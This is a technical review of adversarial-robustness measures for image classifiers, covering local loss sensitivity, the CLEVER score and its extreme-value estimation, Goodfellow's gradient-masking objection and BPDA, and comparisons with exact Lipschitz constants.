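Scaling up the weights raises the sensitivity of misclassified points instead of lowering it. The point (0.5, 0.75) is also 0.1 from the boundary, but on the wrong side, and its sensitivity rises from 3.11 to 49.7 when the weights are multiplied by ten. If a test set has nine points like the first and one like this, the average rises from 2.01 to 5.27, although the sensitivity of nine points falls. Whether the average rises or falls can therefore depend on the model's error rate, even when no point's distance to the boundary changes.

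The first-order approximation also becomes much less accurate as the model becomes more confident. With the original weights, the predicted rise in loss from moving the first point to the boundary is 0.19, and the actual rise is 0.22. With weights ten times larger, the predicted rise is 0.03 and the actual rise is 0.69. *Slope* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) similarly compares the expected and actual rise in loss after one step of an attack to detect gradient masking. This check takes little computation and can be run alongside LLS.

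### Evidence from trained networks

The dependence on scale matters because the size of a network's logits changes even during a single training run. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* adds up the gradient of the loss with respect to each input over training. These gradients rise, peak and then decline, and the norm of the model's weights changes with similar timing. This closely resembles the rise and fall in the linear example, though a real network's boundary also moves during training. Two copies of a model that stopped training at different times may therefore differ in LLS for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

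*The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) gives another reason to be careful with LLS, particularly when it is computed on the training set. The paper cites a proof that the norm of the loss gradient with respect to a batch of inputs is at most k times the norm of the gradient with respect to the weights. In logistic regression with a single input, k is ‖w‖/‖x‖. Training pushes the weight gradient towards zero, so the input gradient must also shrink unless k grows enough to compensate. A low LLS may therefore mean only that the model has fitted its training data.

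Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples to make it harder to attack, offers a rough test of LLS. If a smaller gradient meant a more robust model, adversarial training should reduce the gradient. *The Easy Path to Robustness* reports that it instead increased the mean of the samples' average input-gradient norms, and that fewer samples had low values. Loss sensitivity also rose after adversarial training in *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2022), although most attacks succeeded less often on the adversarially trained model.

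A measure that leaves out the loss gave a different result. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) measures the largest factor by which the layers leading to an internal representation can amplify a small change to the input. Adversarial training reduced this factor. The experiments used different models and data, so they don't isolate the cause of the conflict, but it could be explained by confidence. If adversarial training makes a model less confident, the loss gradient can grow even while the network becomes less steep. The 2019 paper recommends its sensitivity figures only as a sanity check and calls them "far from being an accurate measurement" of adversarial robustness.

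I think these results are fairly strong evidence against using LLS to rank a standard model against an adversarially trained one, but weaker evidence about models that share a training method.

### Comparisons that make more sense

LLS works best when the scale of the logits stays the same. Within a single logistic model, the weights are the same for every point, so among points of one class, lower sensitivity always means a point is further on the correct side of the boundary. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses a logistic model to connect gradient norms with difficulty. Easy examples have smaller norms than hard ones, and an attack widens the difference, more so when the permitted perturbation is larger. In a neural network, the slope varies from point to point, so the ranking is only approximate.

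Comparing LLS between models requires some control of scale. Evaluators can at least use models with the same architecture, training method and input preprocessing, and report accuracy and average confidence alongside LLS. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* goes further by normalising the model, which gives a robustness metric that does not change with parameter scaling.

LLS is also a natural way to monitor input-gradient regularisation, a training method that penalises large loss gradients directly. In its simplest form, it minimises

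L(x, y) + (λ/2)‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For an L-infinity attack, the norm in the penalty should be L1. LLS on new data shows whether the smaller gradients carry over from the training set, but not whether the boundary has moved away. In the linear example, multiplying the weights by 10 reduces the loss at the first point from 0.47 to 0.007 and the gradient norm from 1.89 to 0.33. Both terms of the objective improve, and the distance is still 0.1.

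*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* uses a different regulariser, which encourages the loss to be linear near the training data so that the gradient at a point gives a better approximation of the loss around it. Networks trained this way were almost as robust against strong attacks as against weak ones.

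## The CLEVER score, 2018

CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation without running an attack. It can estimate this distance because it combines gradients with the margin, which local loss sensitivity (LLS) leaves out.

### The cross-Lipschitz guarantee

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved the theorem behind CLEVER. Let c be the predicted class at x, and let g_j = f_c − f_j be its margin over another class j. In a ball of radius R around x, measured in the ℓ_p norm, let

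L_j(R) = the largest value of ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖_q over all points y in the ball,

where q gives the dual norm. They call this the local cross-Lipschitz constant because it belongs to the difference between two logits. The theorem guarantees that the label stays c for every change δ with

‖δ‖_p < min{ min_{j≠c} g_j(x) / L_j(R), R }.

This holds for any R, so an evaluator can use the radius that makes the right-hand side largest.

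The proof follows the margin along the straight line from x to x + δ. By Hölder's inequality, the margin falls by at most ‖∇g_j‖_q per unit of distance, so the total fall is at most ‖δ‖_p times the average of ‖∇g_j‖_q along the line. To change the label to j, the margin has to fall by g_j(x), so ‖δ‖_p must be at least g_j(x) divided by that average. As long as the line stays inside the ball, the average is at most L_j(R), which gives the theorem.

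Bounding the slope of the difference between two logits gives a much better bound than bounding each logit's slope separately and adding the results. Suppose f_c = 101a and f_j = 100a for a single feature a. The two slopes add up to 201, but the margin f_c − f_j is a, with slope 1. Any term that all logits share cancels in the margin and has no effect on the label.

A local Lipschitz constant can also give a stronger guarantee than a global one. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. These sharp changes determine the global constant, which applies even to inputs far from any of them. In their tests on networks with one hidden layer, the guarantee from the global constant averaged 0.13 to 0.69 times the guarantee from the local one.

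They could only compute the guarantee for simple models. It stays valid if L_j(R) is replaced by an upper bound, and they derived upper bounds for classifiers with a Gaussian kernel and for networks with one hidden layer. With more layers, the calculation has to treat almost every path through the network separately. They also trained deeper residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the differences between logit gradients. Attacks on these networks needed changes two to three times as large as on networks trained with standard regularisation, but they had no lower bound to compare with the size of these changes. They described tight lower bounds for deep networks as a major open problem.

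### Replacing the bound with an estimate

Weng and colleagues extended this work by showing that the same bound holds whenever the margin is Lipschitz continuous. It follows directly from the definition of the Lipschitz constant, as in the first section. The earlier theorem required logits with continuous gradients, which excluded ReLU networks.

ReLU networks need a separate proof that slopes determine L_j, because their gradient jumps. A straight line crosses only finitely many points where a ReLU switches on or off. On each piece between these points, the margin changes by at most the steepest slope times the length of the piece. Adding up the pieces shows that the margin changes over the whole line by at most the steepest slope times the line's length.

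The quotient is a lower limit on the size of the adversarial perturbation, although *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes it as an upper limit.

The second extension estimates L_j by sampling, which made the method practical for large networks but gave up the guarantee. Exact computation is unrealistic at that scale. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) gives a mixed-integer programme for the exact constant, but also proves that it is hard even to approximate the constant to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the number of inputs. Computing the gradient at a sampled point, by comparison, takes only one backpropagation. Luo and colleagues consider CLEVER scalable and often tight in practice, but note that it provides no formal certificate.

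### The algorithm

For an input x, its predicted class c and a target class j, CLEVER works as follows:

1. Draw N_s points at random, uniformly, from the ball of radius R around x.
2. Compute the norm ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖_q at each point and keep only the largest.
3. Repeat this for N_b batches, which gives N_b maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper endpoint, to the maxima by maximum likelihood. The fitted endpoint â is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
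5. Return min{g_j(x)/â, R}.

This is the targeted score, which estimates how far the input must move before the model could assign it to class j. The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score over all classes other than c. With ten classes, computing the untargeted score takes nine runs.

Weng and colleagues call the parameter N_b the "batch size" in their pseudocode, although it is the number of batches. Nicolae and colleagues use clearer names in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: the number of batches and the number of samples per batch.

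CLEVER avoids the main fault of LLS, because dividing the margin by a gradient norm cancels the scale of the logits.

Suppose the margin is 2, the largest batch maximum of the gradient norm is 3.8, and the fitted distribution has an endpoint of 4. The score is 2/4 = 0.5. Using the largest batch maximum instead of the endpoint would give 2/3.8 ≈ 0.53. The fit can only lower the score, because the endpoint can't be smaller than any observed maximum.

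Suppose all the samples missed a narrow region of the ball where the gradient norm reaches 10. The true Lipschitz constant is then 10, and the theorem guarantees the label only for changes up to 2/10 = 0.2. The label might still stay the same for every change up to 0.5 if the steep region is not on the way to the boundary, but the score is not evidence of that. If the region fills one millionth of the ball's volume, 512,000 random samples miss it about 60% of the time.

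Goodfellow (2018) constructed models on which sampling fails in this way in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that an evaluator with full access to the model can work around the problem.

### Why a reverse Weibull distribution

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. Its central result, the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of n independent draws from the same distribution. If the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges in distribution as n grows, and the limit is not concentrated on a single value, then the limit belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull family.

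Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint. Gradient norms in the ball cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant, so Weng and colleagues chose this family and took its endpoint as their estimate. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) uses the same reasoning to estimate a Lipschitz constant for a control system. The distribution function is

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a,

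where a is the endpoint, b the scale and c the shape (here c is a number, not a class).

This formula follows from how the gradient norms are distributed near the endpoint a. Suppose the probability that a single norm exceeds y is about k(a − y)^c when y is close to a. Then the probability that all n norms in a batch stay below y is about (1 − k(a − y)^c)^n, which is close to exp(−nk(a − y)^c). This is the reverse Weibull formula with b = (nk)^(−1/c). The scale b is the typical distance between a batch maximum and the endpoint, so it determines how far the fit extrapolates.

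That distance depends heavily on the shape c. Take an endpoint of 4 and let the probability of exceeding y be ((4 − y)/4)^c. With batches of 1,024 samples, the typical gap is 4 × 1,024^(−1/c):

| Shape c | Typical gap | Typical batch maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 3.996 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 3.73 | 0.27 |

For c = 1, the largest sample almost equals the endpoint. For c = 10, an endpoint of 4 has to be estimated from maxima around 2, and halving the gap between the maxima and the endpoint takes 1,024 times as many samples.

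High-dimensional inputs tend to produce large values of c. If the gradient norm has a single smooth peak inside the ball, the points where the norm is within t of the peak fill a volume proportional to t^(d/2), where d is the number of inputs, so c = d/2. That makes c 10 for 20 features and 392 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. A real network's gradient norm may not have such a peak, but the example shows that a batch maximum may provide little information about the true maximum.

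The method also assumes that the maxima of the sampled gradient norms follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which a bounded gradient does not guarantee. Some bounded distributions have tails that thin out faster than any power of the distance to the endpoint, and their maxima follow a Gumbel distribution instead. Weng and colleagues also prove that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values, one for each region in which the same ReLUs are on. A network with two inputs and three ReLUs has at most seven such regions. In very large batches, almost every maximum would equal the highest value, leaving no smooth distribution to fit. Larger networks have so many regions that the sampled norms may look continuous, but experiments are needed to check whether a reverse Weibull distribution describes their maxima.

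### How well the distribution fitted

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on 11 networks. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used four networks each: one with a single hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN), and two defended versions of that CNN. For ImageNet, they used three standard classifiers, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet. They used 500 test images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet, and skipped misclassified images. For every image they chose three target classes: the least likely one, a random one, and the one ranked second. They computed all scores using 500 batches of 1,024 samples and a radius of 5.

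They checked the fit with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the observed maxima with the fitted distribution. At the 5% level, the test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution for 93.3% to 100% of images, depending on the network, norm and target. Most of the figures were above 99%. The lowest was for the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, a defence that caps each unit's output.

These figures are weaker support than they seem. If the maxima followed the tested distribution, a test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of images. Rejection rates close to zero suggest that the test was too lenient, probably because the parameters were fitted to the same maxima that were then tested. A good fit to the sampled gradients also provides no evidence about regions that the samples missed.

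### Comparison with attacks and with SLOPE

A useful score should be below the distances that attacks find, but not trivially small. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with the Carlini-Wagner attack, an iterated form of FGSM, and Wood and Zhang's 1996 method for estimating Lipschitz constants, which they call SLOPE (unrelated to the gradient-masking check of the same name). Like CLEVER, SLOPE applies extreme value theory, but to the slopes between pairs of sampled points instead of gradient norms.

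These are the average L2 distances and scores for random target classes:

| Network | Carlini-Wagner attack | CLEVER | SLOPE, before the cap at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.833 | 1.432 | 8.102 |
| MNIST, CNN | 2.005 | 1.227 | 9.619 |
| MNIST, CNN with distillation | 2.240 | 1.340 | 9.493 |
| MNIST, CNN with bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 37.531 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.673 | 0.597 | 4.806 |
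| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.372 | 0.146 | 2.497 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN with distillation | 0.624 | 0.307 | 4.279 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN with bounded ReLU | 0.303 | 0.103 | 2.944 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | – |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | – |

SLOPE failed as a lower bound because its averages were far above the distances at which the attack succeeded. Wood and Zhang designed their method for functions of one variable, where the line between two points always runs along the gradient. In 784 dimensions, a line between two random points is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. For a linear function, the average slope along such a line is about 1/35 of the steepest slope, so the method greatly underestimates the Lipschitz constant.

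CLEVER did much better. Its average was below the attack's for 10 of the 11 networks in the table, usually between a third and four fifths of the attack's average. The exception was the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, where CLEVER averaged 2.565 and the attack 1.923. An attack distance can't be smaller than the true minimum, so valid lower bounds over the same images can't have a higher average than the attack's distances. Some of the CLEVER scores must have been above the true minimum. CLEVER's average was also higher than the attack's on this network for the other two kinds of target.

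It also happened on the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer when the target was the second-ranked class, where CLEVER averaged 0.599 and the attack distance averaged 0.262. On this network, the attack distance fell about fourfold, from 1.123 for the least likely class to 0.262 for the second-ranked one, but CLEVER barely changed, staying between 0.597 and 0.620.

Averages can hide errors on individual images, so Weng and colleagues also counted the ImageNet images whose score exceeded the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack in L2:

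| Network | Least likely class | Random class | Second-ranked class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |

They point out that the excess on Inception-v3 was usually small, but each of these images has a known adversarial example closer than its supposed lower bound. The true error rates may be higher than these percentages, since a better attack could reveal more scores that are too high.

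In L-infinity, CLEVER never exceeded the attack distance on the ImageNet networks, but the gap between them was much larger. For random targets on ResNet-50, the average CLEVER score was 0.002, while iterated FGSM found changes averaging 0.012. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap may point to an undiscovered stronger attack. A loose bound would produce the same gap, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

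Weng and colleagues conclude that CLEVER matches the robustness indicated by attacks. This holds for large differences, such as those between the MNIST and ImageNet networks, but is less clear for small ones. For random targets, the attack ranks the ImageNet networks ResNet-50, MobileNet, Inception-v3, from most to least robust, and CLEVER ranks them in the opposite order. The attack distances differ by less than 10%, so the attack's order may be wrong, but the experiment gives little reason to trust CLEVER on comparisons this close.

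### Defended networks

One test of a robustness measure is whether it detects a defence that works and ignores one that doesn't. Weng and colleagues computed untargeted scores for 100 test images per dataset:

| CNN | Attack distance, MNIST | CLEVER, MNIST | Attack distance, CIFAR-10 | CLEVER, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| Defensive distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.285 | 0.130 |
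| Bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.159 | 0.045 |

The distances are averages for the Carlini-Wagner attack in L2. Distillation helped somewhat by both measures, with larger gains in CLEVER score (20% on MNIST and 81% on CIFAR-10) than in distance (3% and 46%). These gains are modest for a defence that had stopped nearly all earlier attacks, so CLEVER gave a far more realistic estimate of its robustness than those attacks did.

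For bounded ReLU, CLEVER and the attack distance both fell on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST CLEVER rose by 16% while the attack distance fell by 11%. Weng and colleagues count the MNIST network as one that the defence made more resilient. The rise in CLEVER is more likely to be an estimation error, because the attack distance fell and this is the same network whose targeted scores exceeded the attack distances and whose gradient maxima had the poorest fit.

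### Choosing the radius

A larger radius R can bring steeper regions into the ball, while a smaller one lowers the cap. Suppose the margin is 2, and the largest gradient norm in the ball is 1 + R. The bound is then the smaller of 2/(1 + R) and R:

| Radius R | Margin divided by the Lipschitz constant | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The best radius makes the two quantities equal. Hein and Andriushchenko searched for it separately for each input. Weng and colleagues kept R at 5 throughout, and their average scores were all well below 5. With exact Lipschitz constants, shrinking the ball's radius to just above the score would not have lowered the bound and might have raised it.

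The radius also determines where the samples fall. In d dimensions, the share of a ball's volume within distance r of its centre is (r/R)^d, for any norm, where R is the ball's radius. For an MNIST digit with R = 5, the share within 4.9 is 0.98^784, or about one in eight million, so all 512,000 samples will probably be more than 4.9 away from the digit. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled these networks with average L2 changes of at most 2.64. CLEVER in effect measures gradients at digits covered in random noise of about 0.18 per pixel, and assumes that the slope near the original digit is no steeper than the maximum it estimates from these noisy digits.

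A radius of 5 is even harder to justify in L-infinity. Pixel values in these experiments had a range of 1, so no valid change to a pixel could exceed 1. A sample from the full ball moves each pixel by up to 5 in either direction, which puts about nine in ten pixels outside the valid range unless the software clips them. Hein and Andriushchenko note that the theorem also holds if the maximum covers only the valid points in the ball. Sampling only those points would avoid counting steep slopes at invalid inputs.

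### Batches and cost

Increasing the batch size N_s brings each maximum closer to the endpoint and makes the limiting distribution a better approximation. With a batch size of 1, each maximum would be a single gradient norm, and extreme value theory would give no reason to fit a reverse Weibull distribution. Increasing the number of batches N_b gives the fit more data and makes the estimated endpoint less variable.

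Weng and colleagues varied the number of batches between 50 and 500 while keeping the batch size fixed. The score hardly changed on most networks, and they consider 50 or 100 batches to be usually enough. The exception was again the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, where more batches improved the estimate. They suggest starting with a small number and doubling it until the score settles. This controls the random variation in the fit, but a score can also settle because every run misses the same steep region.

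On a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, a batch of 1,024 samples took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3. With 500 batches, scoring one image against one target class therefore took about 24, 42 and 74 minutes respectively, and 50 batches would take a tenth of that. Untargeted scores take far longer when there are many classes, because the published algorithm repeats the calculation for every rival class. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 500 batches, a single image would take almost 29 days on ResNet-50. Weng and colleagues computed untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

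### A second-order version

In their follow-up paper, Weng and colleagues tried to tighten the bound by including curvature. Let γ be the margin at x, b the dual norm of its gradient at x, and a the largest curvature in the ball, measured by a norm of the matrix of second derivatives. The margin after a change of size s is then at least

γ − bs − as²/2,

which stays positive until s = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a. As before, the bound cannot exceed R.

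In the example from the section on the radius, γ is 2, and a gradient norm of 1 + R corresponds to a = 1 and b = 1. The second-order bound is √5 − 1 ≈ 1.24, compared with 1 for the best first-order bound. The second-order bound is better because it uses the actual slope at the input and lets it grow gradually, instead of assuming the steepest slope from the start.

The second-order score brought mixed gains. Weng and colleagues tested the first- and second-order scores in L2 on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, using 100 batches of only 200 samples and estimating the curvature by sampling as well. The second-order score was higher for 82% of images when the target was the second-ranked class, but for only 24% when the target was random. For random targets, the first-order score averaged 0.049 and the second-order score 0.036, while the perturbations found by the Carlini-Wagner attack averaged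 0.264. The second-order score also requires activations with second derivatives, such as tanh, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

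## Whether CLEVER gives a lower bound, 2018 to 2026

In a note of April 2018, three months after the first CLEVER paper, Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He argued that CLEVER can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example for the same reason attacks can. Both rely on gradients, and a model's gradients may give little information about the nearby inputs that would change its decision, a property called gradient masking.

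### A fragile model with no gradient

Goodfellow's counterexample takes a fragile model g and rounds every input before g processes it. The rounding function is

h(x) = ⌈cx⌉ / c,

where ⌈·⌉ rounds up to the next whole number and c is the number of levels per unit of brightness. With c = 255, the rounding only reduces the input to 8-bit precision, which is how most image files store brightness anyway. The combined model g(h(x)) therefore treats ordinary photographs much as g does, and it is just as fragile. But h is a staircase. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, and a randomly sampled point has zero probability of falling exactly on a jump.

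Suppose an image has a single pixel a with value 0.6, and the margin is 20(a − 0.5). The margin is then 2 and the boundary is 0.1 away. After rounding, the decision changes once the pixel falls to 127/255 ≈ 0.498, so the distance is 0.102. However, CLEVER samples only zero gradients, so its estimated Lipschitz constant is zero. The margin divided by that constant is infinite, and the score is the cap, R. With the radius of 5 that Weng and colleagues used, the supposed lower bound is 49 times the true distance.

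The theorem behind CLEVER doesn't cover this example, because a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow fixed this by replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp. The function is then Lipschitz continuous, and narrowing the ramps can make the probability that any sample lands on one arbitrarily small.

The ramps must be very narrow for CLEVER to miss them on a real image. In Goodfellow's illustration, they take up a fifth of each step. On an MNIST digit, about 157 of each sample's 784 pixels would then be on a ramp, where the slope is five times the original, and CLEVER would find large gradients. A full run draws 512,000 samples, or about 400 million pixel values. For a 96% chance that none of these values falls on a ramp, the ramps can take up only one ten-billionth of each step.

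Ramps this narrow also make the exact theorem useless, since even a perfect estimate of the Lipschitz constant would give a bound that is valid but too small to be informative. In the one-pixel example, the slope on a ramp is 20 × 10¹⁰, so the guaranteed distance is 2 / (20 × 10¹⁰) = 10⁻¹¹. The true distance is still about 0.1, and CLEVER will almost certainly return 5.

### Finite precision and silent failure

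Goodfellow also argues that a model on a digital computer never meets the theorem's conditions. Numbers have a finite number of bits, so any function that isn't constant changes in jumps. For example, each of the narrow ramps above would be about 4 × 10⁻¹³ wide, but 32-bit numbers just above 0.5 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer would turn nearly every ramp back into a jump.

His more practical example is a saturated sigmoid unit, whose output s levels off near 0 or 1. For an input of 20, the true output is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The usual slope formula, s(1 − s), then gives exactly zero. If enough units saturate, CLEVER gives the model a very high robustness score because the gradient has vanished. In practice, saturation had already interfered with attack-based tests of defences.

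A user who knows that a model contains a staircase can remove it, but numerical errors are hard to anticipate or detect. The user then can't tell from a high CLEVER score whether the model is robust or the estimate has failed. I think this is the most serious part of the objection. An attack that fails because of gradient masking at least returns no adversarial example, which may prompt further tests, while CLEVER returns an ordinary-looking number.

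Later work has accepted the counterexample. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) cite it in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* to show that CLEVER is inadequate under some conditions.

### Which kinds of masking matter

Gradient masking covers gradients that are too small, are too noisy or point in the wrong direction. CLEVER uses only the length of the gradient, so gradients that are too small raise the score, but a wrong direction does not by itself.

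Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, treats masking as a matter of degree and gives an example of misleading gradient directions. He trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. It correctly classified 71% of clean images and 88.5% of images altered by FGSM within the same budget. Against projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps instead of one, its accuracy was 0%. In masked networks like this one, the loss rises sharply close to the image and then quickly falls again, so a single large step overshoots the peak. The CLEVER formula implies that such steep gradients would tend to lower the score, but Gomes did not compute it.

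He also lists warning signs that an evaluator can check:

- An attack that uses only the model's outputs does better than one that uses its gradients.
- A gradient-based attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images.
- A larger budget does not reduce the model's accuracy.
- A single-step attack does much worse than a stronger one.

One published defence, Adversarial Interpolation, still classified 4% of images correctly under an unlimited PGD attack. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 73.5% against PGD but 39% against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. These checks could give some of the warning that CLEVER does not. The staircase would fail the second one, because an attack that follows the gradient cannot move when the gradient is zero. But Gomes considers the checks crude and slow, and a model that passes them may still have steep regions that random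 samples miss.

### The reply of October 2018

Weng and colleagues argued in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that such concerns "can be safely eliminated", and made three points about how CLEVER obtains its gradients.

CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax at the end of the network does not affect it. This matters for defensive distillation, which hides gradients by saturating the softmax. Saturated units inside the network still affect CLEVER because they affect the gradients of the logits.

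CLEVER also samples gradients at many randomly perturbed images, so it is likely to sample outside a small region of masked gradients around the original image. This is plausible for high-dimensional inputs, where nearly all the samples are far from the image. But random sampling does not help if the gradient is masked everywhere, as with the staircase, or if the steep region is small.

Their main answer to the staircase is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had proposed for attacking defences that hide gradients. It relies on the fact that a transformation such as rounding usually changes the input only slightly, so h(x) ≈ x. The evaluator applies the real transformation when computing the model's output but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient:

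∇ₓ g(h(x)) ≈ ∇g evaluated at h(x).

In the one-pixel example, BPDA recovers the slope of 20. The score becomes 2/20 = 0.1, just below the true distance of 0.102.

With coarser rounding, the score can still be far too high. Suppose the transformation keeps only the top three bits of each 8-bit brightness value, so that 160 stays at 160 but 159 becomes 128. Let the margin at 160 be 2 and its slope 20 per unit of brightness, where one unit is 255 levels. Lowering the pixel by one level lowers the model's input by 32 levels and the margin by 20 × 32/255 ≈ 2.5, which flips the decision. The true distance is 1/255 ≈ 0.004, but CLEVER with BPDA again gives 0.1, about 25 times too high. A pixel at 191 also becomes 160, but it must drop by 32 levels, or 0.125, to flip the decision, so the score of 0.1 is below the true distance.

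Weng and colleagues say that BPDA lets CLEVER measure a network's "intrinsic" robustness. The example suggests that the score describes the network without the rounding, which may be more or less robust than the deployed model.

They add that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who know how the model processes its input, and that Goodfellow's concern applies to a black-box setting, where gradients have to be estimated from small changes in the output. This isn't quite right, because backpropagation through the staircase also gives zero, which is its true slope at almost every point. They themselves say that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", as it does here.

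Access to the model solves the problem when the evaluator can identify the step that hides the gradient. It helps less when the gradients are hidden as a result of training, because there is no separate step to replace. Using logits or BPDA also doesn't turn an estimate from random samples into a guarantee, which was Goodfellow's first point.

### The second-order score

The same paper's second-order score depends on the largest curvature in the ball. At each sampled point, Weng and colleagues find the largest stretching factor of the matrix of second derivatives using power iteration, a method of repeated multiplication. They then apply extreme value theory to these values.

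For the least likely target class, the first-order score averaged 0.057 and the second-order score 0.051, while the Carlini-Wagner attack's average distance was 0.310. The first-order score was higher for 54% of images. This result and the mixed results for other targets suggest that neither version is consistently tighter.

Goodfellow's objection also applies to the second-order score. Both the slope and the curvature of a staircase are zero at almost every point, so this score would also equal the cap. Even for a smooth network, the samples may miss the region where the curvature is largest.

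### Rounded and compressed ImageNet photographs

Weng and colleagues tested BPDA on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier with 121 layers. They applied two transformations that mask gradients: reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression at a quality of 75%. They chose 100 validation images at random, skipped any that the model misclassified, and computed L2 scores with 200 batches of 1,024 samples:

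| | Second-ranked class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, no transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| CLEVER, 3-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| CLEVER, JPEG | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Carlini-Wagner distance | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%. Weng and colleagues conclude that neither transformation adds intrinsic robustness. The experiment shows that BPDA works on a large network and prevents the implausibly high scores that a staircase function would otherwise produce.

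The paper gives less evidence about whether the scores are lower bounds. It reports one attack distance per target class rather than one for each transformation, so it does not show how far an attacker would have to move an image to fool the model when its input is reduced to 3-bit colour.

### Comparison with exact Lipschitz constants

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) introduced LipMIP, a mixed-integer method that computes the constant exactly in the L1 and L-infinity norms. Jordan and Dimakis could therefore test CLEVER directly, by measuring each estimator's error against the exact value.

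Backpropagation can return a wrong gradient when the input to a ReLU is zero. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the software library PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at zero. Jordan and Dimakis therefore first proved that for almost every ReLU network, backpropagation returns either the true gradient or, at a kink, a value between the gradients on either side. This means backpropagation can reliably be used to compute Lipschitz constants for these networks, and CLEVER's errors on them come mainly from sampling and extrapolation.

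They used two kinds of small network. One had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished the MNIST digits 1 and 7, within L-infinity balls of size 0.1. The other had 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units, and they tested it on synthetic data over the whole unit cube:

| Method | What it gives | Error, MNIST | Time, MNIST | Error, synthetic | Time, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
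| Largest sampled gradient | Lower bound on L | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | Estimate of L | −37% | 20.6 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | Exact L | 0% | 69.2 s | 0% | 38.8 s |
| LipLP | Upper bound on L | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| FastLip | Upper bound on L | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | Upper bound on L | +114% | 20.6 s | +39% | 2.7 s |

Here L is the Lipschitz constant, and the errors are averages. Underestimating L by 37% makes the quotient in the score 1/0.63 ≈ 1.59 times the theorem's bound. On the synthetic data the estimate of L was too high, which is the safe direction for a lower bound, and the quotient was about 22% too small.

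The change of sign is a bigger problem than the size of either error, because an evaluator could correct for CLEVER if it always underestimated L by about a third. On MNIST, the extreme value fit also helped little, since the fitted endpoint was only five percentage points closer to the true value than the largest gradient in a separate random sample.

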